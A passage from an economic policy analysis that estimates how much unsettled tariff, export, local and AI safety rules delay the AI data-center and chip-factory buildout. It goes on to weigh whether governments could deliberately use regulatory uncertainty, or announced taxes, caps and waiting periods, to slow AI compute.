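The same formula, used in reverse, gives the effect of a delay. If the whole buildout slips by three months, it is about 21% smaller at any given date (1 − 2^(−3/9)). If one campus in ten opens three months late, the total is about 2% smaller.

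These conversions depend on growth continuing at the same pace. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. At that pace a 5% shortfall delays the buildout by 16 days instead of 20. If growth slows, the same shortfall means a longer delay. The formula also assumes that the shortfall lasts. If companies build their postponed projects once a rule is settled, the buildout can catch up.

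### A low, central and high estimate

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much regulatory uncertainty slows the AI buildout, so the estimate below is an original calculation. Many of its inputs are judgments. It covers only the effect of uncertainty, not the effect of the rules themselves.

In a study of tariff threats by Caldara and colleagues, worried companies cut their investment by about a fifth of a year's total. As a starting estimate, a typical manufacturer facing an unsettled rule might therefore invest 20% less for a year. Some of the drop in the study probably came from companies expecting higher tariffs rather than from uncertainty, so 20% is more likely too high than too low.

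Builders who lose more by waiting should respond less to uncertainty. In the threshold formula, a project must be worth some multiple of its cost before a company builds it. Raising volatility from 20% to 40% adds 1.7 to that multiple if waiting costs 4% a year, about 0.7 if it costs 10%, and about 0.34 if it costs 20%. If manufacturers lose about 4% a year by waiting, chipmakers 10% and hyperscalers 20%, then chipmakers should respond about two-fifths as much as manufacturers, cutting investment by 8%, and hyperscalers about a fifth as much, cutting it by 4%. Smaller data center companies should cut investment by the full 20%, as manufacturers do, because they depend on lenders who gain little when a campus opens early.

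Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a rule applies equally to all data center builders, and these five cut by 4% while the others cut by 20%, the average cut is about 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 20% = 8.8%.

The exposed spending is the part a company could still delay and might regret under a strict version of the rule. Worldwide data center spending is very roughly $1 trillion a year, judging by the hyperscalers' plans and their share of compute.

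- **Tariffs:** Server tariffs should delay only barely profitable campuses. If that describes a sixth of smaller companies' projects, 5% of all spending is exposed.
- **Export controls:** Building one gigawatt a year in Abu Dhabi would cost about $35 billion. Adding sites in Southeast Asia brings the exposed share to about 5%.
- **Local and electricity rules:** By August, 127 US jurisdictions besides New York had moratoriums, according to Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*. Many cover places where nobody was building. Maine's proposed statewide ban, which the governor vetoed, would have affected less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity. But grid rules in Texas and disputes over power charges reach much further, so the estimate uses 25%.
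- **Safety rules:** The most exposed campuses depend on a few AI developers. Anthropic's spending on compute reached a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Allowing for other developers gives 10%. Long contracts protect some owners. Anthropic must pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by May 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*.

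The shares for chip factories are rougher guesses. Existing and planned factories in the United States face unsettled tariffs and subsidies. Korean companies' plants in China, and projects that depend on their income, face yearly export licences. A safety rule could reduce demand for chips.

| Unsettled rule | Data center spending exposed | Cut in that spending | Loss | Factory spending exposed | Cut in that spending | Loss |
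|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and subsidies | 5% | 20% | 1.0% | 30% | 8% | 2.4% |
| Export controls | 5% | 20% | 1.0% | 10% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Local and electricity rules | 25% | 8.8% | 2.2% | 0% | n/a | 0% |
| Safety rules | 10% | 8.8% | 0.9% | 10% | 8% | 0.8% |
| All | 45% | | 5.1% | 50% | | 4.0% |

Some projects face several of these rules, so adding the rows probably overstates the loss a little.

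The last step is to subtract what other buyers replace. They would have replaced almost everything if memory had been the only limit. But power connections can't move, and some servers were unsold by late November, so the central estimate uses a replacement rate of 60% for data centers. It uses 30% for chip factories because few companies can build one, although another chipmaker can take a canceled order for tools.

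The low estimate assumes that every builder cuts exposed spending by only 4%, as hyperscalers do in the central estimate, and that other buyers replace more of the lost spending. The high estimate assumes that every builder cuts exposed spending by 20% and that other buyers replace little or none of the lost spending.

| Estimate | Loss before replacement | Replaced by other buyers | AI compute lost | Time behind |
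|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers, low | 1.8% | 90% | 0.2% | Under a day |
| Data centers, central | 5.1% | 60% | 2.0% | 8 days |
| Data centers, high | 9% | 20% | 7.2% | 1 month |
| Chip factories, low | 2% | 50% | 1.0% | 4 days |
| Chip factories, central | 4% | 30% | 2.8% | 11 days |
| Chip factories, high | 10% | 0% | 10% | 6 weeks |

The central estimate is that regulatory uncertainty slows the data center buildout by about $20 billion a year. Uncertainty could even be speeding it up slightly, if companies are rushing to build before stricter rules arrive.

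The two delays should not be added together. Postponing chip factories now would mostly reduce chip supply from about 2029. If chip supply were then limiting the buildout, a shortage of data centers would slow it little further.

### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one input at a time moves the central estimate for data centers as follows:

| Change | Time behind |
|---|---|
| None | 8 days |
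| Other buyers replace everything | 0 days |
| Other buyers replace only 20% | 16 days |
| Hyperscalers cut spending as much as smaller companies | 14 days |
| Local and electricity rules affect half of all spending | 12 days |
| Chip sales double every 18 months instead of nine | 16 days |

The replacement share matters most, and it could change quickly. If memory makers catch up with demand, deterring a campus with an unsettled rule will no longer free up anything other builders are short of. The cost of waiting could fall at the same time, which would make hyperscalers respond more to uncertainty. If other buyers replaced only 20%, hyperscalers responded like smaller companies and local rules affected half of spending, the buildout would be about seven weeks behind.

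### What a large effect would look like

If unsettled rules were slowing the buildout a lot, growth in chip sales should have slowed. If their effect went from nothing to a 20% reduction in sales over a year, sales would grow 2.0 times that year instead of 2.5 times. Epoch AI found some signs of slower growth since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between generations of Nvidia chips. A 2% reduction would be far too small to see in these figures. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google's AI chips as in the previous quarter.

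Company spending also suggests that the effect is small. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2024. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026, and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were taking new capacity almost as soon as the company installed it. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, less than analysts had predicted, but expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next one. Higher component prices inflate all of these figures, and companies had committed to most of this spending before many of the 2026 rules appeared.

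Chip rents are a better test of whether unsettled rules are keeping companies from finishing data centers. If they were, unsold servers would pile up while rents rose on the chips already running. In late November, servers were unsold but rents were falling, which suggests weak demand for computing rather than a shortage of data centers.

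## Whether governments can use uncertainty on purpose

In the central estimate, unsettled rules delay the data center buildout by about eight days, which hardly anyone intended. A government that wanted more time to prepare for advanced AI could try to lengthen the delay by deliberately leaving rules unsettled. Doing so requires no vote in Congress, and officials can end the uncertainty whenever they like.

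### Accident, reserve and design

Companies can be unsure about a rule for different reasons.

| Source of uncertainty | What officials have decided | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Nothing yet, because they disagree or haven't finished | Rival AI safety bills in Congress |
| Power held in reserve | Who may act and on what grounds | The president's power to tax imports that threaten national security |
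| Deliberate vagueness | Possibly the answer, which they keep to themselves | The Treasury's 2025 tariff talks |
| Randomness | The odds | Random tax audits |

Whether uncertainty is deliberate matters to a company because officials will prolong it for as long as they find it useful, rather than ending it when they finish their work. But a power that officials hold in reserve may cause little uncertainty. For example, a fire marshal can close any theater, but owners seldom worry because they know what would make the marshal act.

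### The Treasury's tariff talks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended uncertainty as a tactic in 2025. In April he said that President Trump was creating "strategic uncertainty" in trade talks and that it would narrow as countries signed deals, according to PBS NewsHour's *Bessent defends Trump's 'strategic uncertainty'* (2025). In May he argued that other countries would exploit too much certainty, Ma (2025) reported in *Scott Bessent says tariff uncertainty is a tactic*. That month the United States cut its tariffs on China from 145% to 30% for 90 days.

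Bessent meant to keep foreign governments uncertain, but companies were uncertain too. As share prices fell in early April, he had reportedly urged Trump to clarify his aims for investors (Fortune, 2025). When a congressman asked him about small businesses that the tariffs had hurt, Bessent replied that strategic uncertainty was part of negotiating, according to NOTUS's *Scott Bessent Pushes ‘Strategic Uncertainty’ to Defend Trump Tariffs*. He also said that some deals would take until the end of the year, well past Trump's 90-day pause.

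The United States reached framework deals with several large trading partners. These deals are weak evidence that vagueness works, because the partners may have made concessions in response to the high tariffs alone.

The costs are also hard to measure. *The cost of policy uncertainty on investment*, which the International Chamber of Commerce commissioned from Oxford Economics, estimates that policy uncertainty reduced business investment by $202 billion in 2025. The chamber represents companies that want predictable rules, and the estimate covers all economic policy, not just tariffs. *Tariffs, Investment, and the Missing Trade Collapse* (Ferrante, Prestipino and colleagues, 2026) examines why American imports rose in 2025 despite the highest tariffs since the Great Depression. Its explanation allows for an investment boom driven by AI. Much AI hardware was exempt from the tariffs, so the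 boom does not prove that data center builders would ignore a threat aimed at them.

### Central banks that won't promise a rescue

Central banks, which lend to banks that run out of cash in a crisis, have been deliberately vague for longer. Promising to rescue every bank would encourage banks to take bigger risks, but a promise never to rescue one would not be credible, because a large bank's failure can cost the country more than saving it. Many central banks therefore refuse to say in advance which banks they would save, a practice known as constructive ambiguity.

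*Optimal bail out policy, conditionality and creative ambiguity* finds that a central bank should keep bailouts uncertain by choosing at random which qualifying banks to rescue, unless a failure would be too damaging to allow. Eijffinger and Nijskens (2012), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Bank Bailouts and Constructive Ambiguity*, find that a bank facing such a lottery holds more capital and cash than the law requires, unless these cost too much. Their result assumes that the regulator can commit to the lottery beforehand, for example through its legal mandate and reputation.

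The financial crisis was evidence against that assumption. Governments and central banks rescued banks on a large scale in 2008 and 2009, and the European Central Bank then met banks' requests for cash in full. Banks that had expected a rescue were mostly right. Eijffinger and Nijskens also describe Cordella and Levy-Yeyati (2003), who argue against ambiguity. In their model, knowing the rescue policy makes a bank's future more valuable, and the incentive to protect that future outweighs the temptation to take risks.

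A government may restrain companies better when it is really unsure than when it pretends to be. *Uncertainty as Commitment* (Nosal and Ordoñez, 2013) models a government that sees one bank in trouble and can't tell whether the problem is isolated or affects every bank. The government lets the first bank fail in order to learn more. No bank wants to be the first in trouble, so each tries to take slightly less risk than its rivals, until none takes excessive risks. The government doesn't have to bind itself to anything because it really is unsure.

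AI developers might behave more carefully for the same reason, if each feared that its own accident would provoke the first crackdown. But this would affect how they test and release models more than how many data centers they build. Nosal and Ordoñez also find that the restraint weakens when one bank is much larger than the rest. The largest bank expects a rescue even if it fails first, and the smaller banks need only be slightly safer than the largest. AI compute is similarly concentrated, with five hyperscalers owning 71%.

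### Informal threats from regulators

A regulator can also threaten a company without writing a rule. Wu (2011) argues in *Agency Threats* that such threats are most useful when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. A formal rule could lock in bad guesses for years, while doing nothing would let the industry develop without any public say. This argument fits AI well, since the industry is changing quickly and many facts about it are unclear.

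Wu's best-known example is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, asked internet providers to let customers use any application they liked. Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, describes two cases that followed. The commission investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. Within a month the company promised to stop and paid $15,000. In 2008 the commission acted against the much larger Comcast on similar grounds. Comcast sued, and a federal appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2010.

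Brito also describes the maker of Buckyballs, small magnets sold as a desk toy. The company changed its labels and added warnings after reports of children swallowing the magnets, but Brito argues that threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission still drove it out of business.

These cases suggest that threats work best on companies that can't afford to resist. Hyperscalers can afford a lawsuit as easily as Comcast could. Giving in would also cost them far more, since a company that dropped the $10 billion campus in the earlier example would give up an expected $2 billion gain. And a company facing one of Wu's threats knows what it is supposed to do, so it has less doubt than deliberate vagueness would create.

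### Taxes that change at random

Random taxes can encourage investment. Suppose a rack of servers earns its owner $100,000 a year after running costs. A fixed tax of $80,000 a year leaves $20,000. Suppose instead that the government sets the tax at random each year, with equal chances of zero and $160,000, and charges it only on racks in use. The owner runs the rack in tax-free years and switches it off in the others, earning $50,000 a year on average. The average tax rate is the same, but owning a rack is more profitable and the government collects nothing.

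A yearly draw also gives builders no reason to wait, because next year's result doesn't help predict later ones. A random tax on buying servers would instead bunch purchases into the tax-free years.

The effect also depends on when taxes are high. *Risky business* (2022) finds that American tax rates since the Second World War have tended to be low when productivity was high, which encourages investment much as a subsidy would. To discourage AI investment in the same way, a government would have to raise taxes whenever AI was most profitable, in effect imposing a windfall tax that companies could predict.

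Arbitrary treatment can still drive investors away. *Why is Corruption So Much More Taxing Than Tax?* estimates that a rise in uncertainty about corruption from Singapore's level to Mexico's deters foreign investors as much as a 32-percentage-point tax increase. But those investors could go to another country, and a government that wants less AI compute in the world gains nothing if builders move.

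### When a threat would delay a campus

The $10 billion campus is worth $16 billion under a lenient rule and $8 billion under a strict one. Let p be the chance of the strict rule, and d the share of the campus's value that it loses by opening a year late. In billions of dollars, including first-year income of $1.09 billion, the choices are:

Build now: 1.09 + (16 − 8p) / 1.10 − 10

Wait a year: (1 − p) × (16 × (1 − d) − 10) / 1.10

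A company waits once p is high enough. But if p exceeds about 78%, the campus would lose money on average, and a rule that was sure to take effect and had the same average cost would stop it too. Uncertainty itself causes the delay only when p is between the level at which the company starts to wait and about 78%.

| Value lost by opening a year late | Lowest chance of a strict rule that causes waiting | Chance above which expected cost alone stops the project |
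|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 78% |
| 5% | 36% | 78% |
| 12% | 54% | 78% |
| 20% | 65% | 78% |

The 12% row matches the earlier estimate for a hyperscaler whose server rents fall by a fifth each year. Such a company waits only if it thinks the strict rule is more likely than not. To make it wait, officials would have to make the threat that believable while leaving real doubt about whether they would carry it out.

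For the threat of a strict rule to delay construction, the rule must also apply to existing campuses, because even a modest chance of grandfathering can make companies build early. Competitors must face the same threat, or a company that waits may lose its customers to them.

Even a government that met these conditions might not gain much time. If it could put all data center spending under one unsettled rule, instead of the 45% in the central estimate, the average cut would be 8.8%, and the buildout would fall about two weeks behind. If every company cut spending by 20% and others replaced only a fifth of that, the delay would be just over two months. Threatening to shut down working data centers could have a larger effect, but much of it would come from the expected loss, which is a level effect.

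### An answer that is always about to arrive

A government would also have difficulty using uncertainty to cause a long delay. Bernanke argued that companies wait only if they expect to learn something soon, so the government must keep them believing that a decision is near.

Suppose the two rules are equally likely, a late campus loses no value beyond the missed income, and companies think there is a chance h each year that the government will decide. Waiting is then worth 3h / (0.10 + h) billion dollars, compared with $2 billion for building now. A company therefore waits only while it thinks the yearly chance of a decision is above 20%.

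Suppose officials promise a decision within a year, and companies at first see a 90% chance that it will arrive on time. If each missed deadline halves that chance, it falls to 45%, then about 23%, then 11%. After the third missed deadline, companies build. Hyperscalers, which lose more by waiting, would build sooner.

Erica York argues in *Trade Policy Uncertainty Isn't Going Anywhere* that withdrawn threats can also do lasting damage. York notes that an index of trade policy uncertainty stayed well above normal in early 2026, even after the president had backed down from earlier threats. Companies may stop believing each particular threat but still expect some kind of trouble. Investment would then stay lower for longer, but officials would have little control over the size or timing of the drop.

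### Why companies may expect a mild rule

Once companies have built, a government has less reason to be strict. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with houses on a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, but if people build, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

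The same can happen with a campus. Suppose it costs $10 billion to build and is worth $16 billion to its owner under a lenient rule and $8 billion under a strict one. Running it under the lenient rule imposes $7 billion of risk on the public, which the strict rule removes. Society therefore loses $1 billion if the campus is built and run under the lenient rule. After construction, the $10 billion is already spent, so the lenient rule leaves society with 16 − 7 = $9 billion and the strict one with $8 billion. The government then chooses the lenient rule, and a company that foresees this will build.

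In this example, the threat is credible only if the public risk exceeds $8 billion. If the risk is between $6 billion and $8 billion, the government would prefer that nobody built the campus but would not impose a strict rule once it was built. Officials who thought AI compute was dangerous would therefore find it easier to make a credible threat than officials who only wanted a modest slowdown.

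*Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries* (Rodrik, 1989) shows how strongly doubt can deter investment when companies take it seriously. In its model, investors fear that a government will reverse a reform that made their business profitable. If moving into and out of that business costs three-quarters of the capital invested, a 10% yearly chance of reversal discourages them as much as losing 7.5 percentage points of yearly return (0.10 × 0.75).

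An AI campus is easier to abandon because its servers can be moved. If the building and power equipment resell for half their cost and the servers hold their price, the owner loses 21% of the investment, and the same 10% chance costs only 2.1 percentage points a year. If a national rule also halved the servers' resale price, the owner would lose half the investment, and the cost would rise to 5 points a year.

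Rodrik also points out that investment can make a reversal less likely, because companies that have invested will lobby to keep the policy that favors them. This can produce two stable outcomes. Suppose the chance of a strict rule is 70% if few companies build and 20% if many do, and each company waits when the chance is above 54%. Each company should then wait if it expects its rivals to wait, and build if it expects them to build. Hyperscalers in a race are more likely to expect their rivals to build.

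Data centers may be an exception to Rodrik's argument, because building them also creates opponents, who have pushed many local governments to pass moratoriums. But most of these moratoriums stop only new projects, so they encourage companies to get their permits early.

### Courts, other countries and smaller companies

American courts can overturn an agency's rule if the agency can't give a reasoned explanation for it, so an agency that kept a rule vague to discourage building would have to admit that purpose or invent another. The president's powers also have limits. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, according to the Tax Foundation, and the administration replaced them with new tariffs under another law. A speaker at an event held by Equitable Growth, a think tank, said $200 billion in tariff refunds was in question.

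Companies take such rulings into account. If they think a strict rule has a 70% chance of being issued but only a 50% chance of then surviving in court, the chance that it is both issued and upheld is 35%, too low to make a hyperscaler wait. But a lawsuit can also prolong the uncertainty, and informal threats are harder to challenge than rules. Brito notes that when companies have sued over warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration, the agency has argued that it was too early for a court to decide.

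A company can also avoid one country's threatened rule by building in another. Suppose a foreign site costs $0.5 billion more but is certain to escape the strict rule. Building there gains 16 − 10.5 = $5.5 billion, about twice the value of waiting at home. Equitable Growth's *Uncertainty created by ever-changing tariff policies harms U.S. economic growth* warns that some companies already relocate or outsource because the rules may change. The United States has an unusual advantage because its export controls can apply to American chips abroad, but they would not stop a Chinese company that builds with Chinese chips.

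Deliberate uncertainty would hurt smaller companies most. In the central estimate, hyperscalers cut exposed spending by 4% and smaller companies by 20%. If the five largest hyperscalers do 71% of new building, these cuts would raise their share to about 75%, or about 76% if they also bought everything the smaller companies gave up. Officials would then have fewer companies to supervise, but each would have more power to resist them.

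If the threat were a tariff, it would also hurt small firms outside AI. *Effects of Tariff Uncertainty on the Outlook of Small and Medium-sized Businesses*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, found that in April 2025 importers' uncertainty about tariffs was closely linked to their uncertainty about investment and hiring.

Companies would also spend money protecting themselves. The developer in the earlier example, which takes four sites through the permit stage to build one campus, spends $120 million on sites it doesn't use. A tax of that size would at least raise money for the government.

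When the government settled the rule, companies would build many of the postponed campuses at once, as in Stokey's model. Deliberate uncertainty can therefore delay construction but has little lasting effect on the amount of AI compute. The burst of building could also come at a bad time if officials had settled the rule only because AI was advancing quickly.

### The case for using it anyway

Some people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control have proposed overregulating it on purpose. They argue that safety researchers need time that AI developers are using up, and that even clumsy rules would help if they slowed the developers down. They therefore count delayed investment, the usual complaint about regulation, as a reason to regulate.

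Deliberate vagueness has some advantages over heavy regulation. Officials can start it quickly, while Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They can also end it quickly if the danger turns out to be small, whereas a bad law may last for decades. It first delays projects that were barely profitable, so the economy loses relatively little per campus.

If a three-week delay gave researchers the chance to find a dangerous flaw in a new kind of model, it could also be worth almost any amount of lost profit. But delaying a data center may not give researchers that time when they need it, since a campus postponed today would mostly affect the models of one or two years from now.

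Critics of slowing AI object that the most careful developers would obey first and lose their lead to others. Governments that saw a foreign rival catching up might then drop their safety rules. Safety research may also be most productive when researchers can study very advanced models, so slowing down too early could waste some of the time gained. Critics also worry that chips have so many ordinary uses that controlling them strictly would give a government a dangerous amount of power. These objections apply to any slowdown, whether or not officials announce it.

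Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should keep their options open because they know so little. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on preparing to regulate. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, tests of advanced models, better security at AI companies, and higher pay for government experts. They also want rules that officials can update quickly. Fixed thresholds can soon become outdated. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a strong base model with a final run that apparently cost under $6 million.

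This applies the theory of irreversible investment to government. Passing a law is hard to undo, so it can be better to wait and learn first. But while the government waits, companies have to guess what it will choose. Winter and Bullock expect their measures to put a negligible burden on innovation. They calculate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, so the most direct effect would be small.

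Uncertainty could fall or rise as a result. Better-informed officials might write more precise rules, which would narrow the range of possible outcomes. But, as Winter and Bullock acknowledge, a government with more power to act might act too readily, and companies would then see a strict rule as more likely. Winter and Bullock leave broad new emergency powers out of their plan, partly because a government could use them to punish companies it disliked.

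Winter and Bullock don't propose to slow AI, and they call a data center moratorium a bad idea and unrealistic. New York's statewide pause on some permits came three months later, but it was much narrower than a national ban.

### Announced ways to slow the buildout

A government can also slow AI compute without hiding its intentions, and the closest substitute for a vague threat is a temporary tax. Suppose the campus is certain to be worth $12 billion and opening a year late would cost the company 12% of that value. The company gains $2 billion if it builds now and $0.5 billion if it waits. If the government charged just over $1.5 billion on campuses started this year and firmly promised to drop the charge next year, the company would wait. If the company built anyway, the government would collect the money. The tax again depends on credibility, because a company that expected the government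 to extend it would pay it and build now.

A cap limits building directly. If a government let companies buy only 80% of the chips they otherwise would each quarter, the buildout would run about three months behind, however much the companies disliked waiting. If companies could trade permits to buy chips, the most valuable projects would go ahead first. Permit prices would be unpredictable, as they have been in the EU's carbon market, and a national cap would push some projects abroad.

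A fixed waiting period, such as a rule that every new campus sit idle for 90 days after completion, would delay the buildout by about three months. If waiting costs 20% a year, the rule would cut the value of a $12 billion campus by about 5%, or $0.6 billion, so the company would still build. The wait would have to start when the campus is finished, because one that started at groundbreaking would end during construction. Amodei's proposed wait applies to models, not campuses, and would leave most chips in use.

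Winter and Bullock favor rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. For example, a law could require a licence for new training runs once any model passes a certain test of dangerous ability. Companies would then be uncertain about how fast AI improves, which they can study, rather than about what officials secretly intend. Such a rule would do little to slow construction until the event looked likely. The main difficulty is defining the event so that developers can't deliberately avoid triggering it.

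| Method | What companies know in advance | Likely delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague threat | Neither the cost nor the date | Two weeks to two months if it affected all data center spending | Companies stop believing it |
| Temporary tax | Cost and end date | Depends on how companies respond | They may expect an extension |
| Cap | Total amount allowed | About three months for a 20% cut | Unpredictable permit prices |
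| Fixed waiting period | Length of the wait | About as long as the wait | Companies may fit it into construction |
| Rule triggered by an event | The event | Little until the event is near | The event is hard to define |

Limits on new construction also avoid the flood plain problem, because the government acts before anyone has spent money on building. Kydland and Prescott's example works only if building on the plain is legal. A government that banned new houses there would never have to threaten the owners of existing ones. A limit announced long before it starts would still cause a rush to build, so it would have to take effect at once.

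Governments gain more from randomly checking compliance with an announced rule than from keeping the rule itself uncertain. Suppose a developer can save $10 million by skipping a required safety test, and the fine is $100 million. If inspectors visit one developer in five at random, the expected fine is $20 million, so skipping the test loses money on average. Developers know the rule, the fine and the odds of inspection, but not who will be inspected.
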